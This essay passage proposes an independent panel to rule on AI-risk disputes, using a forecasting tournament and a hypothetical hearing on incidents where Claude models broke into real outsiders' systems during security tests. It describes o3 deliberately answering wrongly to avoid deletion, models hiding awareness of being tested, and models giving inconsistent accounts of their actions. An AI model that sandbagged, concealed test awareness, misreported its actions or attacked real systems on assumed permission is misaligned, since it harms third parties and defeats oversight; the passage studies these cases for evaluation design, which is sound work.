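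The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. Nine of the eleven sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and the other two were specialists. All eleven in the "concerned" group were specialists suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by members of the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks the two groups read, wrote forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

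The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely, with about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

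Four questions divided them:

- How long will it take for AI to be far better than people at everything relevant?
- How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction?
- Would killing everyone remain difficult even for an advanced AI?
- How well will society respond to the danger?

The institute asked both groups when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

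The participants also looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that would most change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair by 1.2 percentage points, or about 5%. A panel could therefore rule correctly on that question and leave most of the disagreement in place. The concerned group most wanted to know about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics most wanted to know about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power.

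The study had only 22 participants, and a different group might have changed their views more. The journal version is Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Later evidence has somewhat hurt the forecasters' reputation. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a September 2025 check on an earlier, larger tournament run by the same institute. Both superforecasters and specialists had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI then achieved. These errors are a reason to trust sceptics less about the speed of progress, but they provide little evidence about whether fast progress would be fatal.

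Mazur's version of the science court, with a referee and no judges, therefore suits forecasts better than a panel that votes. The referee could add dated questions to the two lists, and a panel could rule on each question as it fell due. Such rulings might have more effect than the 5% suggests. Both groups said that seeing whether their peers changed their minds would be highly informative, so a ruling that persuaded a few respected sceptics could persuade others.

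### Three obstacles

Evaluation awareness threatens any ruling that depends on tests. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways a model that recognises a test can mislead the testers: it can hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, or it can behave better than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI's o3 hid its ability on a chemistry test after it came across a note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then gave wrong ones. British government testers found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Someone reading its reasoning would therefore have missed most cases.

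O'Brien recommends keeping models' reasoning readable, giving evaluators access to their internal workings, and watching models closely after release. A panel could also repeat a test with stronger and weaker hints that it is a test. If the model behaves the same way each time, its awareness of being tested probably matters little. After a release, the panel could draw on evidence from ordinary use, as METR (2026) did for Opus 4.6.

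Secrecy is easier to manage. Developers want to protect their methods, and nobody should publish a model's answers about building a weapon. Charnock and colleagues set out three levels of access. Evaluators can only question the model at the lowest level, can see some of its internal calculations at the middle level, and can see everything and retrain it at the highest. Other industries already protect secrets during outside inspections with confidentiality agreements, reading rooms, accounts that expire and logs of who opened which file. Leaks remain a risk. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. A company could propose redactions, but the panel should decide any disputes over them itself and could refuse cuts that would hide the reasons for its ruling.

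The shortage of independent experts may be the hardest of the three to overcome. The people who know most about frontier models often work or have worked for a developer, or have friends who do. METR has published opinions on so many of these disputes that it would have to be a witness in most of them rather than a judge. Money is less scarce. METR, for example, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026.

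Like the implant panels, an AI panel could take its members from neighbouring fields, such as statistics, computer forensics and experimental psychology, and let AI specialists testify. The members would need time to learn the subject. The search for the national implant panel's members took six months, and a search for an AI panel could take as long. A standing list of people who had already passed a conflict-of-interest check and had some training would save most of that time.

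### A hypothetical hearing

The hearing described below is hypothetical, but the incidents and Anthropic's results are real.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out on 30 July, and the company added a fourth incident in September. In each incident, a Claude model was told during a security test that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and it broke into outsiders' real systems. At first Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they had concluded that the targets were part of the simulation. In September it wrote that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and that it should have relied less on what the models said they believed. Its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

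If the first explanation is right, isolating the tests properly would fix most of the problem, but if it is wrong, the models need to change as well. Suppose a regulator must choose between these remedies, and the law gives it 30 days to answer the panel's findings in writing. A duty to respond was one of the features associated with credible rulings in earlier cases. Anthropic no longer defends its first explanation, so the panel would have to appoint someone to argue for it, as the US energy agency appointed critics of fusion designs in 1977.

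Oregon's four months set the length of the schedule:

| Weeks | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Preserve the evidence, narrow the claim, and choose four panel members from a standing list |
| 4–5 | Agree on the experiments and publish the plan |
| 6–9 | Run the experiments |
| 10–11 | Each member writes a separate draft, and both sides see all four |
| 12 | Two-day hearing |
| 13–15 | Settle redactions and write final reports |
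| 16 | Publish the ruling |
| 42 | Review it |

The claim that "the models acted as they did because they took their surroundings to be simulated" covers several models that behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real website, and when researchers asked it at various points whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. It went wrong by assuming it had permission. An early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, though it usually treated its targets as part of the exercise. Both sides could narrow the claim by listing these points as agreed facts.

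That leaves Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, both of which wrote repeatedly that the internet they had reached was fake. The referee might word the disputed claim like this: "When the model was about to take a harmful step, strong evidence that the systems were real would have at least halved the share of runs in which it went ahead." An experiment can test this claim without settling whether a model can believe anything.

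A panel made up of a statistician, an investigator of computer break-ins, an experimental psychologist and a machine-learning researcher would cover the main subjects. Members would disclose every payment, however small, because a payment of $500 caused trouble in the implant case. They would also disclose whether they had taken part in an earlier statement on the same question, because of what happened in the hormone case.

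**Ordering matched reruns.** In a matched rerun, researchers put the model back at a chosen moment in the original transcript, change one thing and let it continue. The panel could order five versions:

1. no change
2. an irrelevant addition of the same length
3. hints that the systems are real
4. hints that they are fake
5. a plain statement that they are real

If each side chose three moments and the panel ran every version 50 times from each moment, it would do 300 runs per version and 3,000 for the two models. With a rate near 45%, the difference between two versions would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, provided the runs were independent. Repeating whole sessions would take far longer. The original sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours each, so 300 repeats of one version would take the model 3,000 to 10,200 hours.

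Small design details could decide the result. Anthropic found that a reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. Every edit must therefore go in the same place. Anthropic also relied on AI graders and could not check all their work, so the panel should have people grade a sample without knowing which version they are reading.

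The panel might find something like what Anthropic found in its published reruns. In reruns from one moment, hints that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the hints. When told unmistakably that the systems were real, it never carried out its original plan, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The research model backed off in 5.5% of unedited runs, in all runs where researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and in none where they inserted a statement that it was simulated. The advocates would argue over whether inserting these statements is a fair test, because it gives the model a conclusion instead of evidence.

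### What 300 clean runs would prove

The regulator would also want to know whether a newer model is safer. Suppose the panel runs the newer model 300 times and sees no harmful act. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the limit is about 3/n. With 300 clean runs the limit is about 1%, which could mean 10,000 harmful acts in a million similar sessions. With 3,000 clean runs it is about 0.1%.

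The runs must be independent, and repeats from the same moment usually aren't. In the worst case, every run from a given moment turns out the same way, so 300 runs from six moments amount to six observations, and the upper limit is 39%. Starting from many more moments, with fewer runs from each, would largely solve this.

Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence more. Suppose that a model recognises 80% of tests, as Opus 4.6 did in Britain, and always behaves well when it does. Then only about 60 of the 300 clean runs provide evidence about ordinary use, and the upper limit rises to 5%. If the model recognises every test, none of the runs do, and adding more would only measure more precisely how the model behaves when it knows it is being tested.

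In these incidents, the effect may be reversed. Anthropic built a simulated version of the test and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. They might behave better on the real internet, so the simulation could overstate the danger.

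A panel could reduce this problem by using real servers and accounts whose owners had agreed to the attack, so that a model calling them fake would be wrong. The panel should also look at a separate case described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after British government testers deliberately gave it internet access.

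### From questions to a ruling

At the hearing, both sides would question the developer's staff and the people who ran the experiments. Training decisions would be a good subject for these questions. For example, Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version without them, partly because employees found that version much more usable, but now thinks leaving them out was a mistake.

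Models' accounts of their own actions would be unreliable evidence. An admission that its actions might do real harm appeared in 13% of Mythos 5's answers, but in 27% when researchers told it that the answer was private. When they asked why it was continuing despite a small chance of harm, it retracted the admission in 56% of cases. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words found signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 steps at which Mythos 5 had described its surroundings as simulated. These tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. The panel should ask how often the tools are wrong before giving their output much weight.

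If the panel's experiments matched Anthropic's, its ruling on each model might say:

- **Research model:** yes, more likely than not. But it had read the evidence selectively, counting 31% of what it saw as signs of a real system, when a separate copy of the model counted 66%.
- **Mythos 5:** no, as far as hints are concerned. Only unmistakable evidence changed what it did.
- **Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6:** no, as both sides agreed at the start.
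- **No finding** on whether Mythos 5 sincerely held the view it kept stating.

The advocate for the first explanation could reasonably object to the ruling on Mythos 5. A model that thought its surroundings were probably fake might ignore hints that they were real but still stop when it was certain, so its belief about them did matter. The critic could answer that going ahead despite a known chance of harming strangers is reckless, whatever the model thought was most likely. The regulator can act without settling this disagreement, because on either view better isolation alone would not be enough for Mythos 5.

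The national implant panel gives a rough idea of the cost. It spent $940,000 on its members over three years, or about $26,000 a month, and prices have roughly doubled since then.

| Item | How the figure is scaled | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four panel members | The implant panel's monthly rate for four months, doubled | $210,000 |
| Lawyers for the panel | The implant panel's $1.16 million legal bill, scaled the same way | $260,000 |
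| Computing | What METR used in the Hugging Face investigation | $400,000 |
| Secure rooms and engineers | A guess | $200,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1.07 million** |

The computing figure is also uncertain, because METR spent its credits mostly on analysing transcripts, not on reruns. Oregon's advisers managed without their own lawyers, and doing the same here would save a quarter of the total. METR may already be collecting some of the evidence. By September it had an agreement with Anthropic to investigate these incidents for at least eight weeks. The agreement gives it wide access to transcripts and to staff, who can share confidential information.

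The panel would review its ruling after six months, or earlier if the developer replaced the models. The panel's account of the incidents would still hold, but nobody should apply its finding on Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 without new runs. These would mostly require computing time and a few days of the panel's work, because the plan and the test environment would already be in place.
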